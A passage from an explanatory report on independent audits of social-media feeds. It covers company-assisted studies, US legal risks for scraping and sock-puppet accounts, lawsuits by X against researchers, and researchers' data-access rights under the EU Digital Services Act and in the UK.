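Courthouse News reported that *Science*, which had published the original study, printed a reply from its authors and an editorial about the dispute. The original paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat was correct but did not mention that the baseline had changed partway through. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

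The same measures affect a later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), which measured exposure across 231 million US Facebook accounts. Sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. For three months, Meta also removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of a group of nearly 16,000 consenting users. Their exposure fell by about 70%, and none of the ten outcomes the researchers tracked on each platform changed measurably.

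In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu praises the experiment but notes how little it changed. It removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, from feeds Meta was already moderating. Sources that the fact-checkers had missed also counted as trustworthy. The result is good evidence that removing a few more posts for three months did not change minds, but we can infer little from it about the effects of years of exposure or about a platform with no fact-checking.

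### What outsiders could not have measured

Volunteers could never have supplied the figure for 231 million accounts. Heavy consumers of unreliable sources are a small minority and may be less willing than others to install researchers' software, so even a large panel could miss them. Other gaps come from what a company can control and record:

| What researchers want to know | From outside | With the company's help |
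|---|---|---|
| What people see in the phone app | Desktop extensions can't record it | The platform's records cover it |
| Which feed participants used | Mostly self-reported | The platform can check |
| Effect of years without an algorithm | Only people who chose the chronological feed | Twitter's random 1% |
| Effect of removing certain sources | Only in participants' desktop browsers | Meta did it in the feeds themselves |
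| Changes to the algorithm during the study | Outsiders may never learn of them | The company knows, but its partners may not |

Studies done with a company's help are also less independent of it. The 2026 Meta paper had 30 authors, 12 of them current or former Meta employees, and all its measurements came from Meta's own systems. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text, but Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model for future research.

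Outsiders can't repeat such a study if the company no longer wants to take part, and sometimes the company can't repeat it either. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the authors acknowledge that the intervention they tested is therefore no longer possible there.

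## Contracts, lawsuits and computer-crime law in the United States

Researchers who test a platform without its permission keep their independence but take on legal risks. In the United States, they can be prosecuted or sued under computer-crime law, sued for breach of contract if they break the platform's terms of service, or sued over harm to users' privacy or to the company's equipment or business. These claims are separate, so a researcher who is safe from one may still be exposed to another.

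The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues is a useful example. The team ran 1,120 automated accounts with invented names and birth dates, and routed each through an internet address that matched its claimed location. The software paused between actions to imitate a human user and saved the posts X displayed, along with each poster's handle. When X locked an account, the software completed the email verification and continued.

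| Legal risk | What could trigger it in this audit | Who could act | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | Reading logged-in pages through false accounts | Federal prosecutors or X | Prosecution, damages |
| Breach of terms | Fake accounts and automated collection | X | Bans, damages, a court order to stop |
| Privacy and other civil claims | Storing users' posts, burdening X's servers, publishing damaging findings | The users or X | Damages, an order to delete data |

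### What counts as a computer crime

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under it if they have suffered certain losses. For auditors, the main question is whether a website's terms of service determine who has authorisation.

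*Sandvig v. Barr*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in March 2020, came closest to answering it. Christian Sandvig, who had helped write the 2014 classification of audits, was originally a plaintiff, but by the end only two computer scientists, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, remained. They planned to post fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether the sites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. Because this would break the sites' terms, they faced a threat of prosecution, which they argued violated their right to free speech.

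Judge John Bates ruled that the CFAA does not make it a crime merely to break a consumer website's terms. In his reading, a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password that shows who is entitled to the information. Terms of service are long, change often and go largely unread, so they give people poor warning of what is criminal. Making it a crime to break them would also let every website owner decide what counts as a crime.

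The ruling concerned criminal liability under the CFAA, and Bates noted that researchers who break terms of service could still face consequences in civil law. He dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was not a crime, and he did not decide the free speech question. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, which the plaintiffs' own lawyers call "just one judge's opinion" in ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*.

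Some audit papers describe the 2020 ruling too broadly. In a footnote, Morosini and colleagues link to the 2020 opinion but cite it as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms for research purposes. An earlier ruling in the same case, from 2018, was less favorable to researchers planning to use sock puppets. According to the ACLU of D.C., the court found in that ruling that the CFAA prohibited the fictitious accounts, but it let the researchers continue their constitutional challenge.

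The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) describes the case of a police sergeant who was allowed to use a licence-plate database for police work but searched it in exchange for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The CFAA covers people who enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not people who merely have a bad motive for looking at information they are allowed to access.

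This helps auditors whose only offence is to use a site for a forbidden purpose. But in a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can put information off limits. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a written rule might do so if it bars all access to an area, but notes that much of the opinion supports the opposite view.

### Public pages and fake accounts

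*hiQ v. LinkedIn* is the best-known case about scraping, which means using software to copy data from a website. hiQ, a data analytics company, collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about whether the CFAA applied to public pages, and upheld a temporary order protecting hiQ's access. The ruling was a strong sign in favour of scraping public data, but it was not a final judgment that such scraping was lawful.

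hiQ then lost on the contract. In November 2022 a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, as Neuburger (2022) reported in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*. The settlement a month later was severe. According to Neuburger's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022), hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn in violation of its terms. It also had to delete its LinkedIn profile data and the software it had built to collect or use such data. The two companies agreed these terms between themselves, so they set no precedent.

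In the settlement, hiQ separately conceded that LinkedIn "may establish liability" under the CFAA because hiQ had used fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. Sock puppets on X also access pages behind a login, so the Ninth Circuit's opinion on public profiles does not directly protect them.

Under Bates's reading, Morosini and colleagues probably did not violate the CFAA. They used the passwords to their own accounts and saw what X would have shown any registered user with the same history. Logging in with another person's password would be riskier.

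Continuing after a clear order to stop would also be riskier. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that a person can violate the CFAA by continuing to access a company's computers after it explicitly withdraws permission. Bates did not decide whether a warning letter would withdraw access to an otherwise public site. A temporary lock that X offers to lift by email is weaker evidence of withdrawal than a letter from its lawyers. A team that opened new accounts after receiving such a letter would be in a much worse position than one that had only been temporarily locked out.

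Prosecution seems unlikely. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that breaking a website's terms was not enough to justify federal charges under the CFAA, and gave fictional accounts on hiring sites as one example. But this is department policy rather than law, so a later attorney general can change it. During *Sandvig*, a senior official had testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not impossible.

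### What a breach of terms can cost

Contract law is a more realistic threat. When Twitter became X, its terms already prohibited scraping without its consent. The audit collected data automatically and used false profiles, which is the kind of conduct such terms are meant to prevent. A good purpose is not normally a defence to breach of contract.

The company still has to show what the breach cost it. X could cite server use and the time its staff spent investigating, but a few accounts reading posts in a browser cause little measurable damage. Companies can try to avoid this problem by setting the damages in their terms. On November 15, 2024, during the audit, X introduced terms that set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accessed more than a million in 24 hours. Morosini and colleagues recorded just over 200,000 posts in 24 days, far below the limit, but a team measuring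 the supply of political posts across the whole platform could exceed it.

Courts may also refuse to enforce a ban on scraping. In 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data. He reasoned that X was trying to give itself something like copyright over posts that its users had made public. Courthouse News reported that he also doubted X's concern for privacy, since X let others copy the same posts for a fee. X could still ask to amend its complaint.

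### Privacy and other civil claims

The audit also recorded posts by people who had never agreed to take part and sent those posts to GPT-4o. A privacy claim over posts that anyone on X could read would usually be difficult. The risk increases if researchers collect private messages or locked profiles, or publish a dataset that includes posts users have since deleted.

Companies can bring their own claims under state law. In its settlement, hiQ accepted liability for misappropriation and for "trespass to chattels" (interfering with someone else's property, in this case LinkedIn's computers). A company that dislikes an audit's conclusions can also sue for defamation or for interference with its business. Matias and colleagues point out that an audit can also harm the company's employees, because the company may blame them for the errors the audit reveals.

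### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

A platform can stop a project without going to court. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to Facebook's official advertising data.

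Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that those people were advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. An FTC official wrote that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook never sued the researchers, so no court ruled on the dispute.

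### X's lawsuits

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that publishes reports on hate speech and misinformation. According to X, CCDH scraped tweets with a program called SNScrape and used another organisation's login to get data from Brandwatch, a company licensed to analyse Twitter data. One resulting report estimated that ten reinstated accounts would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising. X alleged that at least eight advertisers paused their spending after seeing CCDH's work, and claimed tens of millions of dollars in losses.

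In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a lawsuit that combined a contract claim over scraping with a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) claim over a borrowed login. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" and relied partly on a California law that lets defendants get weak lawsuits over public debate dismissed early.

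X argues on appeal that it sued over unlawful access and scraping, and that CCDH is an activist group rather than a news organisation, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. The first argument would be stronger if X had asked only for the cost of the scraping. Most of the money it sought was for advertising revenue it lost because advertisers read the reports. If the reports were false, X could have sued for defamation and tried to prove it.

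The Ninth Circuit heard arguments in the appeal on September 30, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, and had not ruled by early December 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions don't always predict how they will rule. Even if CCDH wins, it will have spent more than three years defending itself.

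X's dispute with Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, is more directly about audit methods. In November 2023 Media Matters published screenshots of major companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued days later, alleging that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, then refreshed the feed until the pairings appeared. If that is accurate, the screenshots show that such pairings could happen but are little evidence of how often ordinary users saw them. An audit would be much harder to attack if the auditors reported how they set up the account and how many ads they viewed.

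X sued the watchdog Media Matters in several places, including Texas and Ireland. A California judge ordered X to halt the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The delay was 15 months (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges*). The ruling did not decide whether Media Matters' original article was misleading.

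### Closing the official route

Researchers have turned to scraping partly because companies have restricted the official alternatives. In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end the free data interface that had given academics access to large numbers of tweets, and researchers reported quotes starting at $42,000 a month for its larger packages. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to researchers whose applications are approved, most of them at universities and nonprofits.

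A company that controls the only lawful source of data can refuse to renew access after an unwelcome study. American researchers have no general right to demand access, unlike approved researchers under European Union law.

### The case for a safe harbour

Platforms have good reasons to restrict automated access. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used an app to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy. Fake accounts deceive real users and distort advertising figures, and LinkedIn and Glassdoor gave evidence in *Sandvig* about their efforts to remove such accounts. Commercial scrapers can copy a company's data to build a rival product. Platforms cannot easily tell a researcher's bot from a spammer's, and almost anyone can claim to be doing research.

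A company that can approve or reject every audit can choose who scrutinizes it. Asking permission would also often spoil the test, because the company might treat the auditor's accounts differently. The Knight Institute and other civil liberties groups argue that courts should refuse to enforce a scraping ban when a company uses it to avoid the high standard of proof it would face in a defamation case.

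A safe harbour would protect researchers from these claims if they met certain conditions. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add one to its terms for projects that informed the public and protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt it. Even if it had, the exception would have been voluntary, so the company could have withdrawn it later.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have created a federal safe harbour for people who collected platform data themselves through scraping, donated data or research accounts. To qualify, they would have had to protect users' privacy, avoid misleading users and avoid placing a serious burden on the platform. The bill would also have let researchers apply to the National Science Foundation and required platforms to give data to approved projects. Senators from both parties introduced it in December 2022 and June 2023, but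 neither version passed.

Morosini and colleagues could probably have met these conditions, because their accounts published nothing and browsed at a human pace. King and colleagues posted 1,200 messages for strangers to read, which would be harder to reconcile with a rule against misleading users. The conditions seem a sensible compromise because they address the platforms' concerns about privacy and server load without giving companies a veto. Platforms could still detect and suspend research accounts, so auditors would still lose data.

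### Can the government require disclosure?

A law that forces platforms to release data must satisfy the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms moderate political content. It sent both cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts under its own content standards, and that a state may not force it to change that mix to improve political balance.

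An audit that proves a political slant does not prove that the platform broke the law. A newspaper may favour one party, and *Moody* gives much of a platform's moderation similar protection. The majority did not decide whether that protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. A company that defends its feed as a neutral reflection of engagement could therefore weaken its claim that the feed is protected speech.

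*Moody* left more room for disclosure rules. The Texas and Florida laws also required platforms to explain individual moderation decisions, and the Court told the lower courts to ask whether this requirement would unduly burden expression. Under an older precedent, the government can often require businesses to publish information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial".

Courts disagree about how far states can require platforms to report on their moderation. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report whether and how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The judges thought those provisions forced companies to take positions on contentious issues. California later agreed not to enforce them.

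In August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan upheld a similar New York law. Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech law* (2026) reports that Judge John Cronan considered the required information factual and reasonably related to helping people choose which social media to use. He wrote that all businesses exercise judgement in deciding what to offer, and gave Burger King's menu as an example.

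Neither law would give auditors the posts and view counts they need to test for bias. A law requiring such data might be easier to defend because view counts are factual, unlike a definition of hate speech, which is a judgement. Platforms could still object that the data would reveal their editorial choices or that collecting it would be too burdensome.

### Federal pressure on researchers

Since January 2025, the federal government has treated parts of this research field as a threat to free speech. On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of pressuring platforms to suppress Americans' speech. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation. The next month, the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters about its dealings with other groups and advertisers. A federal judge blocked the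 demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

In May 2025 the State Department also announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considers responsible for censoring Americans. In December the press reported instructions to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or disinformation research. Later that month the department barred five Europeans, including CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, and the leaders of two other groups that monitor online hate or disinformation. Ahmed was living in the United States as a permanent resident, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

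The administration argues that such groups did more than study platforms. CCDH, for example, published a report blaming twelve people for almost two-thirds of anti-vaccine content, and X alleges that the group demanded the removal of certain users. People who think those users had a right to speak can reasonably call this a campaign for censorship. But asking a private company to remove a post is also speech, and the censorship charge does not apply to people who only measure what a platform removes. Restrictions based on a person's field of work could affect both those who campaign for removals and those who only measure them.

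Private lawsuits have also put pressure on researchers. One accused disinformation researchers of taking part in censorship, and a court dismissed it in 2026. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that the suit had already succeeded in suppressing speech by then. Some of the work at risk tests complaints made by conservatives. For example, Jaidka and colleagues checked whether Twitter was more likely to shadow-ban right-wing accounts.

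## Rights to platform data in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to get platform data. Paragraph 12 covers data already visible on the platform, such as public posts and view counts. Paragraph 4 covers data that only the company holds, such as records of how it ranked each feed. Access under paragraph 4 opened in October 2025 and could let researchers answer questions that no outside audit can, but no application had succeeded by mid-September 2026.

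Both routes apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which generally means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population.

### Public data and vetted access

The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the full text of the article. The two routes differ mainly in who decides and what data they cover:

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
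|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at universities and other research organisations |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Typical data | Public posts, comments, view counts | Users' exposure histories, recommendation data, moderation records |
| Usual form of access | The platform's research interface | Whatever the regulator specifies, such as a secure data room |

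Under both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need. Those who want non-public data must also promise to publish their results free of charge. If they meet all the conditions, the regulator makes them "vetted researchers" for that one project.

The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse or elections. A study of viewpoint bias before a European election should qualify, because hiding one side's lawful posts could affect both free expression and the vote. Applicants don't have to prove beforehand that the risk exists, since the article covers research that helps to detect it. A study only of American voters would probably not qualify.

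Every EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its EU base decides on vetted access. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when it surveyed researchers (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). For these platforms, a German team can apply through the German coordinator, but that office only gives the Irish one an opinion. Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

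### From application to data room

Suppose a team at a German university wants to know whether a video platform based in Ireland held back one side's posts before a national election. The team asks for eight weeks of records from a random sample of 20,000 German accounts. For each time a user opened the feed, the records would show the posts the system considered, the engagement it predicted for each, the penalties and filters it applied, the final order, and how long the user watched.

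The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the "delegated act" that filled in the details of Article 40. Its examples of data that researchers can request include recommendation data, individual exposure histories, the results of tests on new features, and changelogs for moderation systems. Ranking logs are not on the list by name but seem to fit. The request would go through these steps:

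1. **Application.** The team applies through an online portal. It proves its affiliation, explains why it needs eight weeks and 20,000 accounts, and describes how it will protect the data. Viewing histories can reveal political opinions, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive, so the team must also state its legal basis for using them.
2. **Decision.** The Irish coordinator has 80 working days to decide, though it can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the date and method of access, and publishes a summary.
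3. **Objection.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or its protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
4. **Mediation.** A platform that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, which the coordinator can refuse. Mediation must start within 20 working days of the request and can last up to 40 more. If it fails, the coordinator's decision stands.
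5. **Access.** The platform provides the data along with codebooks and changelogs that explain it.

If every step took the full time allowed, the team would wait almost eight months, plus whatever time the request gave the platform to deliver the data. The results would come too late to affect the election being studied.

The platform would probably object that the logs reveal its ranking formula. The coordinator would then weigh how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already reduced it. Under the regulation, commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions, but they don't automatically justify a refusal.

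The likely compromise is a secure data room, a computer system in which the team can analyse the records without receiving a copy. Each researcher has a separate login, and the operator keeps usage logs. The operator must also provide enough computing power for the project. Either the platform or a third party can run the room, but the team would do better to ask for a third party, because the platform might learn from the usage logs what the researchers are looking for.

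### What the logs could show

In this invented result, the team has calculated the right-leaning share of political posts at each stage:

| Stage | Right-leaning share |
|---|---|
| Posts the system considered | 45% |
| Posts left after filtering | 44% |
| Top posts by predicted engagement | 54% |
| Posts users saw | 50% |

An outside audit would record only the last figure. From the logs, the team can see that ranking by predicted engagement raised the right's share by ten percentage points and that later adjustments lowered it by four. The team could then find out which adjustment caused the drop. If it was a penalty for spam, people from both sides could read a sample of the penalised posts and judge whether the posts deserved the penalty.

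The TikTok election audit could not rule out that Democrats saw more attacks on their own party because they watched such videos for longer. A European team with viewing records could test that explanation. It could also see demotions directly and study what people see in the phone app.

Ranking logs would be weak evidence of intent, and the team would depend on the company to supply them accurately. The team could check their accuracy by running some sock-puppet accounts during the same weeks, recording their feeds, and requesting the logs for those accounts too. Bruns reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS also recommended combining official access with scraping and data donation.

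### The dispute over "data"

The law gives researchers access to "data" but never defines the word. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines what companies told the Commission while it was drafting the procedure. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the word to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data for researchers, for example by building new logging systems.

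Meta's argument could defeat the imagined request. A platform may calculate thousands of predictions each time someone opens the app and delete them moments later, and it can validly object to a request for records that don't exist. It could also reasonably argue that a right to see data is not a right to have a company produce it. But saving existing predictions is a smaller demand than inventing new measurements, and companies should not be able to escape scrutiny by deleting their records quickly. The coordinator has to consider whether a lack of data is permanent or temporary, so the team might be able to ask the platform to keep the predictions for eight future weeks. No published decision has tested this.

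Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold. According to Annabell, Meta and Google mostly link to existing datasets and interfaces, while TikTok's tables mostly list numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando listed the widest range, including tests of new features and documents about moderation. Researchers can request data missing from a catalogue, but they have to guess that it exists.

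The EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, adds further uncertainty. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines cover recommendation systems, advertising and risk assessments but have no section on researchers' access, so applicants must still work out their own legal basis.

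Very large platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In the guidelines, the Board asks platforms to present this option as prominently as the profiled one and to stop profiling people while they use it. This could help auditors, because a feed without profiling would give them another baseline, though not a neutral one, even on platforms that have no chronological feed.

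### The first applications

By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications for non-public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media and covered subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Weller said in September that coordinators had still not approved any applications.

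One refusal is public because the applicants wrote about it. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data about paid political content, prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar, wanted hard-to-reach public posts and non-public records, such as posts users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish coordinator refused the request on February 19, 2026.

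The application failed on five of seven counts. The researchers had not proved that they worked for a research organisation, because they sent documents in a language the Irish office does not accept. They had also said too little about their commercial independence, security measures, reasons for needing the data and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they wrote the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data-protection officer from the start. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so later teams will probably do better.

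Strict checks make sense for data on what thousands of people watched, especially after Cambridge Analytica, but they may deter small institutions without specialist lawyers from applying at all. This team failed on many counts even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure and both universities had experience of handling research data. Researchers comparing platforms must also meet the requirements several times, because each platform needs a separate application.

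### The Commission's case against X

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data, which platforms have had to provide since 2023. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in researchers' access. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, list four failures: X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications poorly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and prohibited them from collecting data independently.

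According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision indicates that other platforms can't use high prices to restrict research, reject people because of their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. The Commission also rejected X's narrow definition of systemic risk.

On July 16, 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X must process applications faster, give eligible researchers public data free of charge, and stop prohibiting them from scraping it. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The national coordinators' joint board had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it,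 but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

X's promise on scraping contrasts sharply with its conduct in the United States, where it has sued researchers for scraping. But Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has only agreed not to forbid scraping in its terms, so its software could still block scrapers' accounts. The promise also covers only eligible researchers and public data.

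In the same period, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken the same rule because their burdensome procedures and tools left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. The companies can respond before any final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Researchers can also go to court to seek data. Tech Policy Press reported in March 2026 that a group had won a legal fight for access to X's data under the DSA. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the EU's own courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the Act against large platforms, so it is unclear how many others could do the same.

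### What research interfaces leave out

Getting access doesn't guarantee good data. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) compared posts shown to two sock-puppet accounts with the data that Meta's and TikTok's official research interfaces returned for the same posts. One account browsed Instagram's Explore feed during the 2024 US campaign, and the other browsed TikTok's For You feed before Germany's 2025 election. Together they recorded over 4,000 posts.

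| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts available to researchers | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields available for those posts | 17% | 42% |

The Instagram figure closely matches the effect of a rule that Meta has since relaxed, so it is less alarming than it looks. Meta used to give full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would have excluded 49% of the posts in the sample. It lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current minimum would exclude 2.5%. Meta made this improvement by changing its own definition of public data, and it could change that definition again.

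The missing fields matter more for audits of bias. Web browsers receive fields whose names suggest they record content warnings, limits on sharing and demotion, but the research interfaces don't provide them. The companies don't document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to infer their meaning. The TikTok percentage comes from an earlier comparison in 2023, and the Instagram percentage comes from a single post.

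Disappearing posts are a more lasting problem. By March 4, 2025, 46% of the political TikTok posts in the sample were no longer online, compared with 21% of the others. The size of the gap is uncertain because, judging by the percentages, only about a tenth of the posts were political, and all of them came from one account's feed. Users may have deleted many of the missing posts themselves.

Missing posts can create a false partisan gap. Suppose a feed shows 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning posts, and the platform later removes 40 of the left-leaning posts and 20 of the right-leaning ones. A researcher who then collects the posts through the official interface will find 60 and 80, and may conclude that the feed was 57% right-leaning. The feed was balanced, but moderation removed more left-leaning posts, and the interface does not show those removals. Researchers can avoid this mistake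 by recording posts as they appear, as sock-puppet audits do.

Other restrictions make large studies difficult. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and Bekavac and Palmieri say that collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all. New TikTok videos can take 48 hours to appear, and view counts can be up to ten days out of date. Meta and TikTok also require researchers to delete records of posts that later become unavailable. For non-public data, the 2025 regulation bars platforms from imposing deletion rules that could hinder the research, unless the coordinator has included those rules in the request.

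### Auditors paid by the platforms

Very large platforms must also assess their own systemic risks every year and pay an outside firm to audit their compliance. These auditors have internal access to the company, but they rarely test what users are shown. Bekavac and Palmieri write that the auditors have mostly checked procedures. For example, an auditor can confirm that a platform has a process for assessing risks to free expression without learning whether its classifier wrongly removes more left-leaning posts than right-leaning ones.

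Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the 2026 reports give most attention to child safety, along with generative AI and scams. They caution that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and X switched firms after receiving the only critical report of the first round. Auditors do sometimes find that their clients broke the rules. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second consecutive year, after the site refused to verify all visitors' ages. X's data-access audit in 2027 could be more useful if the auditor compares what the research interface returns with what users see, as Bekavac and Mayer did.

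### Courts and ChatGPT's designation

Several companies have gone to court to avoid designation and the duty to share data that comes with it. The EU's General Court rejected Zalando's and Amazon's challenges, and both have appealed. In October 2026 it also rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat, which the Commission had already removed from the list of designated platforms.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. Companies have four months to comply with the additional rules, which therefore start to apply in December. The public route will probably be of little use for ChatGPT because most answers appear only in private conversations. Vetted access could be much more valuable, because with a sample of real questions and answers, researchers could measure how often ChatGPT refuses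 to discuss each party, without guessing what voters ask. Such conversations can reveal more about a person than a viewing history, so a coordinator would probably insist on very strict safeguards.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has a legal power to create a similar system but apparently does not have one in operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. The Act gives researchers no right to data until ministers make those regulations. In July 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, set out three options: clarifying existing law, creating new duties for a regulator to enforce, or having an independent intermediary manage access.

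Researchers were still asking for better access in September 2026. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) gives the example of new protections for teenagers that Meta has agreed to in the United States and the British government expects to see in the UK. Independent researchers would need platform data to find out whether these protections work. Boutopoulou is the lead author of a report for a taskforce on access to social media data.

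Even with regulations in place, a study of political bias might not count as online safety research, because Britain's Online Safety Act deals mainly with illegal content and harm to children. Researchers' best argument would be that the Act also requires the largest services to treat a wide range of political opinions evenly when they moderate content of democratic importance. Checking properly whether they do so would require the platforms' own data.

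In the meantime, British academics can apply under Article 40, because applicants do not have to be based in the EU. Their research has to concern risks in the EU, though, so a team in Manchester could request ranking logs from before an Irish election but not a British one.
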